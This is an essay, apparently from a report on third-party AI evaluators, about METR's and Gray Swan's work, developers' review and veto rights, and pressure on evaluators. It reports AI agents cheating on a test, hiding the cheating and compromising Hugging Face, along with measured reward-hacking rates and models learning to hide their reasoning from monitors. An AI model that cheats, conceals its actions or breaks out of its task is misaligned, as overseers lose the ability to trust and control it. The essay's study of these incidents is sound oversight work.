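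The press can reach all these readers at once. Reporters need a sentence and a chart that stay accurate when people repeat them without the report, and these are harder to produce than they seem.

### How METR gained readers

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and ran early tests on GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and didn't let it fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). The final version had improvements relevant to weaknesses the team had seen, including the ability to take in more text at once. The work was confidential, and the team had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the release.

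OpenAI described METR's tests in GPT-4's system card, and some people began to think METR was an auditor. METR corrected them in a public statement, saying that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not claimed to provide meaningful oversight. It described the work as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. In a later online discussion, METR explained that it didn't want people to believe that it had official relationships with all the developers and that it would speak up if something was badly wrong.

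The correction protected METR as well as the public. If one of those models had caused serious harm, METR would have shared the blame for an audit it never had the access to carry out. But the label "auditor" has persisted. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI in September 2026 about what it had allowed its "partner auditors" to investigate in the Hugging Face case. Hawley did understand that OpenAI set the limits on their investigation.

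A graph brought METR a much larger audience in 2025. It showed that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months over six years, a finding that Business Standard counts among METR's best known. People could grasp the trend without knowing anything about the tests. But METR later acknowledged that many of them thought it applied to all tasks, when METR meant software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in the blog post, which many people would have read instead.

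Meanwhile, METR responded to five official US government consultations between June 2023 and March 2025. The last response, *Response to Request for Information* (2025), introduced METR by citing its tests of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it carried out with their developers. The confidential pilots had led to this work, which METR could cite publicly.

On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee about rogue AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700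 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined to appear. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about AI capabilities, safeguards and incidents, and that several lawmakers supported him on incident reporting.

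Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, testified at the same hearing and spoke more freely. A senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He explained that researchers studying one OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Anyone who heard only the first three words would think that people could no longer read AI reasoning in general. Apollo Research has committed to communicating "truthfully, directly, and accurately", including with governments. A very short answer can easily be direct without being accurate, and a witness can't count on others to include the explanation when they repeat it.

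### Starting with a public ranking

In *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, invited the public to make 25 anonymised models break their rules, aiming to rank the models by how well they resisted. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 sets of tests, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Anyone may reuse the results with attribution.

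An evaluator needs no invitation to rank models that anyone can buy or download, and it can name every product. Such a ranking is useful to buyers. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter said that a company hosting a downloadable model itself wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

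The press picked up the ranking within days. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* carried the line "The end of reward hacking?" at the top (reward hacking is the technical name for this kind of cheating), but it also reported double-digit rates for models from five companies. It quoted Gray Swan's warning that even a small rate adds up when agents face many temptations to cheat each day. Gray Swan's announcement didn't quite match the coverage. It gave the lowest rates as 0.7% to 9.5%, for five models that didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator should settle on one set of numbers before launch.

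A buyer who checked a different ranking in October would have seen different numbers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, with an 11% chance of cheating. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39%. On Gray Swan's tests, Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, and four OpenAI models did at least as well. Newer OpenAI models may explain part of the change in order, but not the difference between Opus 5.5's two scores. The tests use different temptations, so both scores can be right. A buyer can't use either one to predict how often the model will cheat on the buyer's own work.

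Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes about them and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. An announcement praising OpenAI's models should have mentioned this tie but didn't. However, the results don't seem to favour partners. Google's models did best against hidden malicious instructions, and attackers beat a model made by Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner, 94.3% of the time.

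### METR's rules for a summary

In an August 2025 note explaining its approach, METR describes two extremes. An evaluator could tell readers only the conclusions it believes are right, but if its view of the world is wrong, it will pass on the error. Or it could publish only the data and let readers interpret it, but people in a hurry will misunderstand it in predictable ways.

METR tries to describe its findings as accurately as it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper, because if it doesn't summarise them, someone who knows less will. It treats charts the same way. Many people will see only the chart, so its title should state the result and the most important caveats.

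METR also tries not to seek clicks when that would make readers' understanding less accurate, and it avoids building emotionally charged tests that it doesn't consider meaningful. It accepts that this will sometimes reduce its influence. A young organisation will find that harder to accept than METR did, because it has no readers yet and a frightening result is the quickest way to attract them.

### The programmer trial

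METR wrote the note after an experiment whose result surprised almost everyone, including its own staff. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their large, mature software projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour, and most recorded their screens.

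The order of these steps matters. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. Here the programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so it was harder for AI to change what counted as a task. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers calculated:

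change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative result means that AI saved time. The raw averages gave +34%, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the forecasts and arrived at +19%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the findings look like this:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
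|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the programmers | 76 |
| What the programmers believed afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% slower. Its lower end was close to no effect, so the evidence that AI slowed the programmers down was fairly weak. The evidence that they had misjudged AI was much stronger, because the whole interval was far from the 24% time saving they had forecast.

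METR had two possible headlines, "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and "AI Slows Down Developers." The first had better statistical support and was more likely to hold in other settings. It was also more comfortable for METR, because many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and worried that people would take a slowdown as proof that AI was useless. METR chose the second as its starting point, then added as much context as it could to the chart's title and subtitle, such as the programmers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

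METR reasoned that the slowdown was a real measurement, and that playing it down would have meant trusting its own beliefs over its data. This was a good reason, because the result seemed at odds with METR's time horizon graph, and an evaluator that softens results that conflict with its earlier work is unlikely to notice when that work is wrong. METR could still have put both findings in the headline by saying that AI slowed these programmers down while they thought it was speeding them up.

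Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including the programmers' familiarity with their projects and AI's unreliability. They found evidence against six and nothing clear on the other ten. They warned that AI might well save time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that later models might save time even in the setting they had studied.

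### Two opposite misreadings

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the original group's time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

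METR thought the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers wouldn't join because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. The study was therefore missing many of the cases where AI helped most, and METR called its data "only very weak evidence" about how much the benefit had grown.

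METR's wording was less careful than its reasoning. Its February post announced "a speedup of -18%", meaning that the original group of programmers took 18% less time, but the phrase could also mean that they got slower. METR's first paper had usually avoided this confusion by leaving out the minus sign when it called a result a speedup. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, says that the follow-up left the original group's result "essentially unchanged", apparently a misreading of the figure as a slowdown almost as large as the first one. Others took the figure as good news and left out METR's doubts about it. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrected posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. METR could have made both mistakes less likely by writing, "These programmers took 18% less time, but the data are too weak to rely on."

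The correction also spread more slowly than the original finding. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* says the slowdown had been "all over the place", but its writer didn't find METR's February update until months later. An evaluator whose result is out of date should put the new one at the top of the original page, where people following old links will see it.

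The headline that METR rejected has held up better over time. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gains were this large. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly people in the first trial had judged AI's effect.

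### Reticence and suppression

METR didn't need any AI developer's consent for the programmer trial, because it paid the programmers and used tools that anyone could buy. In its note, METR said that independence left it free to share important results without commercial constraints. It was less free in the Frontier Risk Report. METR acknowledged that its relationships with the four companies affected its decisions to leave out some unflattering claims and avoid comparisons.

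Readers can't distinguish reticence, which is claiming no more than the evidence supports, from suppression, which is withholding a supported claim because it would hurt or annoy someone. In both cases, the claim doesn't appear in what they read.

METR has a reasonable case for omitting the claims. It says they were hard to defend and had little relevance to the risk it was assessing. A weak accusation can do lasting harm to a company, and a company that rebuts it can use the mistake to discredit the rest of the report. Comparing the companies could also have misled readers, because each company decided what to redact and the most open one might easily have looked the worst. If METR had announced a ranking in advance, some of the four might have refused to take part, leaving the public with no report.

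METR disclosed that it had dropped weak "unflattering" claims about companies, but it didn't mention dropping equally weak flattering ones. If it filtered only the unflattering claims, the report is more favorable to the companies than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in it is true. The people who decided which claims were solid and relevant also needed the companies to cooperate again, because METR hoped to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

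Leaving out comparisons between companies is harder to defend as caution, because some of them may have been well supported. A legislator or a buyer needs to know whether one company is worse than the others, and that company has less reason to improve if nobody says so. Kolter hopes the Gray Swan tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, which can happen only if the results name the companies. METR avoided comparisons in return for access. That concession may have been worth making for a first attempt, and METR disclosed it, but it shouldn't count as scientific caution.

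### Publishing evidence before verdicts

In a September 2026 essay, Cotra argues that the field first needs far more concrete evidence about whether people could lose control of AI and what companies are doing to prevent it. Having outsiders verify developers' safety claims, the subject of much public debate that month, should come later. Cotra says evaluators should work like scientists, coming up with hypotheses, looking for inventive ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

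She expects developers to learn from one another this way, since rivals find it socially and legally hard to share details in private. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate over safety standards, and they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Readers could also judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

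That last benefit matters most to a new evaluator, which has no reputation to support a verdict but can show people what it found. An established evaluator may find publishing its evidence less attractive, because doing so also exposes its mistakes.

Cotra works at METR and admits its own practice falls short. In the Hugging Face report, METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't share its prompts or code. She still believes a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. This is probably too generous, since METR's investigators chose which of the agents' messages to quote and readers can't see the rest. Her approach also takes readers a lot of time. A senator or a reporter won't study transcripts, and METR warned in a note that hurried readers misunderstand bare data. Evaluators will still have to write summaries, but experts can check them when the evidence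 is public.

Publishing evidence would give an evaluator another way to handle unflattering claims with weak support. Suppose it finds that staff at one company ignored an alert three times, but can't tell whether this was typical. It could report the three incidents and its uncertainty without accusing the company of carelessness. If confidentiality prevents even that, it could publish its rule for omitting claims, confirm that it applied the same rule to flattering claims, and state how many of each kind it omitted.

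## Handling a developer's objections to a finding

After an evaluator decides what its evidence supports, it usually shows the developer a draft of the report before publishing. Some of the developer's objections will be right, because its staff know their own systems better than an outsider does. Others will be attempts to make the report less embarrassing. The evaluator has to tell these apart and record its reasoning so that readers can check it.

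### Four things a developer may ask for

| Request | Should the evaluator agree? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Yes, if the developer supplies evidence | The old wording, the new wording and the evidence |
| Protect a secret | Yes, if it falls into a category both sides agreed in advance | That something is missing, what kind of thing it is, and whether a conclusion depends on it |
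| Publish the developer's reply | Yes | The whole reply, under the developer's name |
| Change a conclusion | Only if new evidence or a better argument has changed the evaluator's mind | The old conclusion, the new one and the reason |

Evaluators should welcome corrections. A review can also reveal the developer's mistakes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked whether training had put pressure on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

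Redactions that protect secrets are harder to record. In its November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR warned that it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Even then, an evaluator can tell readers whether a conclusion depends on the missing material.

A developer may argue that a conclusion is wrong, and the evaluator should listen, but the developer's displeasure isn't evidence that the conclusion is wrong. To check that it is responding to the argument and not the displeasure, the evaluator can ask whether the same argument from a stranger would have changed its mind.

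Developers don't always make clear which of these things they want, and a request to soften a conclusion may look like a request for accuracy. In 2021, Google's lawyers edited a paper by the company's researchers about how language models can leak their training data. According to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, one of the paper's authors, Nicholas Carlini, told colleagues that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required the authors to delete a finding that the AI leaked copyrighted material. Google denied trying to control the tone and said the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately.

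Both accounts could be partly true. The lawyers also struck out "breach", which may have been a fair correction because the word has a legal meaning, but changing "concerns" to "considerations" corrected nothing. With a published list of the edits, readers could have told the corrections from the other changes without relying on either side's account.

### A fair procedure

An evaluator can write six steps into its contract before the work starts:

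1. The evaluator sends the developer a numbered list of draft findings, each with its evidence and a rating of how much it matters.
2. The developer has a fixed time to comment, perhaps ten working days. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator publishes anyway and tells readers that the developer didn't respond.
3. The developer answers each finding in writing and states which of the four things it wants. The evaluator replies in writing.
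4. The evaluator publishes a log of every change of substance it made after the developer saw the draft, with the reason.
5. The developer's reply appears beside the report.
6. After publication, anyone can report an error to a named contact. The evaluator dates each correction, notes it at the top of the report and keeps the old version online.

Numbering the findings keeps the discussion on particular claims, which evidence can settle, rather than on the report's general tone. If a developer disputes only findings 3 and 8 out of 20, readers also learn that the report's best-informed critic did not object to the other 18.

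A deadline prevents a developer from delaying a report until nobody cares about it. The deadline may need to be later for a finding that would help attackers. Phone calls are useful for clearing up misunderstandings, as long as someone writes down what the two sides agreed.

The log is easy to neglect. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the start that they changed no conclusions after Anthropic's comments, and they describe the changes they did make as minor wording, clarification and an improvement in method. This helps, but readers have to accept METR's view of what is minor. For METR's GPT-5 report, some of the detail appeared in an online comment by Sato, who works at METR. Sato wrote that the removed material included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some specifics about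 the assurances METR had sought from OpenAI, and that none of the removals affected the conclusions or tone. A list like that belongs in the report itself, where the people relying on it will look.

### METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research section

METR followed several of these steps when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development (R&D), in AI itself or in other risky fields. Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe this way was very low.

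| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shared non-public evidence, and the review officially began |
| 25 March | METR sent Anthropic a draft list of itemised disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sent a draft of the review |
| 27 April | METR sent two versions, an original and an updated one |
| 8 May | METR published both |

#### The survey of 16 staff

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

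Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered the published sentence inaccurate. An accurate version would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

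One answer would not have changed much, and METR had larger objections to the survey:

- "Below 50%" was the lowest answer available. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
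- The survey's opening told staff that it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.
- METR's own trial with programmers had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but progress could speed up dramatically without it, for instance if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

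METR rated each issue by how much it affected Anthropic's conclusion. It rated the missing low answers as significant, and the small sample and leading wording as minor. These ratings show which issues matter most and give the developer specific judgments to contest.

#### A right conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's report didn't establish this. Based on that report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

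A developer could reasonably ask why an evaluator that agrees with it should publish pages of criticism. The criticism matters because Anthropic will use similar arguments for later models, without months of reassuring experience to support them. A weak survey did no harm with Opus 4.6, but the same survey could miss a dangerous model. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option below 1% or letting respondents give any percentage.

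In November, METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but this time it thought the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

#### Why METR published two versions

METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response to the review, so it published both its original criticism and an updated review, with an appendix listing the differences. Readers of the original alone would soon have found criticism of sentences no longer in the report, and readers of the update alone wouldn't have known what Anthropic first wrote.

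METR removed two issues from the updated version. The significant one was the miscounted answer, which METR expected Anthropic to correct. The minor one was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's software, but the risk report left out "modest" and so slightly overstated what the staff had ruled out. The verdict was the same in both versions.

METR advised readers to use its original review because it assessed the report as METR had received it. This was right because the updated review credited Anthropic with corrections that METR only expected it to make. METR promised another update if changes in the revised report materially affected METR's opinions. It would be safer to wait for the developer's revision, check it, and then publish the second review.

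METR had used the method before. It published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, one for the 11 February text and one for the 3 March text (METR, 2026).

#### Anthropic's veto

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the automated-research review. It could also redact sensitive information, but METR could then disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic made no redactions and allowed publication. METR explained that the two sides were still piloting the process and said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. In October, after the pilot, Anthropic still held a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which had begun before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators.

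### METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

An evaluator may also comment on a developer's methods before the developer finishes its tests. The developer can then act on the advice, but the public needs to know which parts the developer followed.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models that anyone could download and retrain. It would not be able to add safeguards to downloaded copies, so before the release it trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether an attacker could raise it to the "High" level in OpenAI's safety rules. It asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, to review the method.

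METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had limited its request for advice to certain subjects and to steps it could complete within 14 business days, so METR gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. It also gives OpenAI's reasons for declining the other three urgent ones. The main examples are below. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can fix faulty laboratory procedures.

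| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Adopted | An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran the models on a corrected one |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Adopted | OpenAI added procedures containing deliberate errors |
| Publish clear criteria for a "High" rating | Disputed | OpenAI counts this as done; METR counts it as partly done |
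| Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, on all tests | Declined | OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for "High" | Declined | The test was imperfect, but nothing else measured the same ability |
| Compare the results with closed models, counting their refusals as failures | Declined | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so OpenAI expected to learn little |

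METR counts all six of its urgent recommendations as at least partly addressed, so the three that OpenAI declined probably came from the other reviewers. OpenAI's refusal to drop ProtocolQA is easy to defend, because METR wanted more work on the test and OpenAI could hardly both improve it and abandon it. A developer that gets conflicting advice has to reject some of it, so the share of recommendations it adopts is a poor measure of how seriously it took the review. Its reasons for declining the others are a better measure, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them.

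Readers can see small differences between the two organisations' accounts only because both are available. METR credited OpenAI with eight of the 17 recommendations, while OpenAI claimed nine. The dispute over the criteria for "High" probably explains the difference. OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" based on test results, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, explain why it chose them or say how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw the results.

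METR wrote its review under an agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the text, and it disclosed one material edit in a footnote. In the passage on the criteria for "High", METR's draft had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft of that paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR did so without changing its conclusions.

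That is the right way to record a removal, but the request is troubling. Developers need to be able to share rough drafts, and few would do so if evaluators published every difference between drafts. But this difference concerned the one urgent recommendation OpenAI hadn't fully met. Readers know something about it changed, but they don't know whether the change made the paper clearer or vaguer.

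METR's account appeared on 23 October, 11 weeks after OpenAI's. Until then, readers had only OpenAI's version of how it had treated METR's advice. Developers and evaluators should agree to publish such accounts on the same day.

### A dispute in public

In May 2025, Anthropic publicly contested a finding by a journalist who had compared the company's conduct with its promises, much as an evaluator might. Anthropic sorts its safety measures into AI Safety Levels, and in 2023 it promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without keeping this promise.

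A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision in October 2024. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define how capable a model would have to be to reach the fourth level. Obsolete published this reply but kept its conclusion, because the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy didn't set out in detail. A note at the top of the article recorded the added response and clarified that a marked-up document on Anthropic's website did discuss the change.

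The main benefit of having this argument in public is that readers can follow it and decide who is right. But the correction left in place the article's statement that the latest policy "doesn't publicly define" the fourth level, several paragraphs above Anthropic's denial, so someone who stopped reading early would have missed the dispute. A correction should appear next to the disputed sentence as well as at the top.

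Anthropic's response to METR's November assessment of its research was much friendlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the heavy redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. This concession makes his defence more believable. But he posted his response on X, so later readers of METR's report may never see it.

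### Why approval is different from reply

Giving the developer a right to reply gives readers more information. They can discount the finding if the reply is good, and they can see whether it is evasive. The evaluator also has a reason to be careful, because it knows that an expert opponent will respond in public.

A right to approve publication lets the developer decide which findings readers see. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 30 of them critical, and developers block half of the critical ones. Readers then see 85 reviews, and only 15 of them (about 18%) are critical. Every published review may be accurate, but readers can't correct for the missing ones because they don't know how many the developers blocked.

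A developer's veto mainly makes favourable reports less convincing. When METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, the veto gave readers little reason to doubt the criticism, since Anthropic had no motive to insist on it. If METR had praised the survey, readers would have had to wonder whether a harsher review could have appeared. A developer that expects good results therefore has a selfish reason to give up its veto.

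Anthropic weakened its veto by allowing METR to disclose, throughout the process, that the review was under way. If an announced review never appears, people can ask why. An evaluator that can't remove a veto should at least insist on the right to announce the review at the start.

Approval also puts the developer's lawyers and communications staff in charge of judging how worrying a test result is, which they are no better placed to do than the evaluator. They can recognise confidential material, and a check for it is a reasonable condition of access. A contract should therefore separate that check from approval of the whole text.

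### What a private settlement hides

Even when a developer has no veto, it and the evaluator can settle their disagreements before readers learn of them. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR disclosed that an earlier version of the review had listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed.

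METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of its points, and the published report was probably better for it. But the numbers don't show why any particular issue disappeared. Anthropic might have supplied missing evidence, which would strengthen its safety argument, or rewritten an overconfident sentence, which would make the argument more modest. It might also have shown that METR had misunderstood, which would be a reason to read METR's other criticisms with more caution. Readers also can't tell whether a developer changed its practices or only its description of them.

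Private disputes over wording can also hide useful information from readers. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with that figure, so a check for factual errors alone would have passed it. Readers learned how uncertain the company was only because METR could publish the disagreement.

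In its updated review, METR reports no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. If METR had published only that version, the miscounted survey answer could easily have stayed private, and readers would have had no reason to look more closely the next time Anthropic summarised a survey of its own staff.

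## Resisting pressure when access can be withdrawn

A developer that gives up its veto over a report can still influence the evaluator. It picks who does the work, sets the dates, decides whether to invite the same people back, and may be trying to recruit them. People who want another invitation may soften their findings without being asked.

NPR quotes METR's disclosure that working with non-public models and using companies' products for free "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

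### How developers can apply pressure without an order

A developer can pick an evaluator known for mild reports, or one whose expertise doesn't cover the product's worst problem. Reuters notes that experts worry about independence for this reason. Readers can't detect a biased choice from a single report, because its writers may be sincere. The pattern shows only over several releases, so readers should compare the evaluators named in a developer's successive system cards and ask why any are no longer listed.

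Anthropic has published its criteria for choosing an evaluator, which include holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Outsiders can use these criteria to object to a bad choice. But Anthropic applies them itself, and an embedded team that works in the developer's offices and on its computers can hardly avoid depending on it operationally. Having someone else assign the evaluator, as Koivula and Tlaie's proposed common fund would, would be safer. Even the Illinois audit law and the FRONTIER Act leave the choice to the developer.

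Short deadlines limit what an evaluator can find. In a report, the signs of a short deadline are missing tests, few attempts at each task and a finishing date just before the product launch. SecureBio disclosed all it needed to about its four days with Astra, but most readers of a system card won't look up a separate disclosure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR he expects the shortage of time to get worse. An evaluator can agree in advance on the minimum tests needed for an overall verdict, and withhold the verdict if it can't finish them. It can also keep testing once the model is on sale.

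An evaluator who hopes to be invited back is more likely to soften a report's tone than to change its numbers. A reader might notice a serious finding deep in an appendix, or a summary milder than the evidence. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The investigators said their main conclusions stayed the same.

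Working with several developers only partly protects an evaluator against losing access. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could survive losing any one of them, but it couldn't use its access to the other four to learn what was happening inside the fifth. Public terms are a better defence because they make a withdrawal visible. Anthropic prominently announced METR's access, and would have to explain why if it ended the arrangement after a harsh report.

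So far, Anthropic has kept inviting METR back. METR lists a project in March 2026 that found several new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring systems. In May, METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research didn't support the conclusion. It then tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September and published two more reviews in the autumn. This is good evidence that criticism doesn't automatically end the relationship, but weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat a small evaluator whose disappearance nobody would notice, or how the company would respond to a finding that threatened a product launch.

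Developers can also hire an evaluator's staff. A staff member hoping for an offer may avoid upsetting a potential employer, and readers will learn of this conflict of interest only if the report discloses job talks, as METR did for one assessment of Anthropic. Financial auditing addresses a similar conflict with a cooling-off period. In the United States, an audit firm generally can't audit a client for a year after a member of the audit team becomes that client's chief executive or a senior finance officer.

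Copying this rule directly would let a developer get rid of a troublesome evaluator by hiring one of its leaders. Under a better rule, the developer would promise not to approach anyone working on an assessment until some months after publication. If one of those people started job talks with the developer, the evaluator would take them off the project, have a colleague recheck their work and disclose both steps. People could still change jobs, which isn't always bad for outside scrutiny. Tomek Korbak came to OpenAI from the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research, and both then argued inside OpenAI for working with outsiders.

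### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni said he had also worked on it.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, to help read the agents' logs. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

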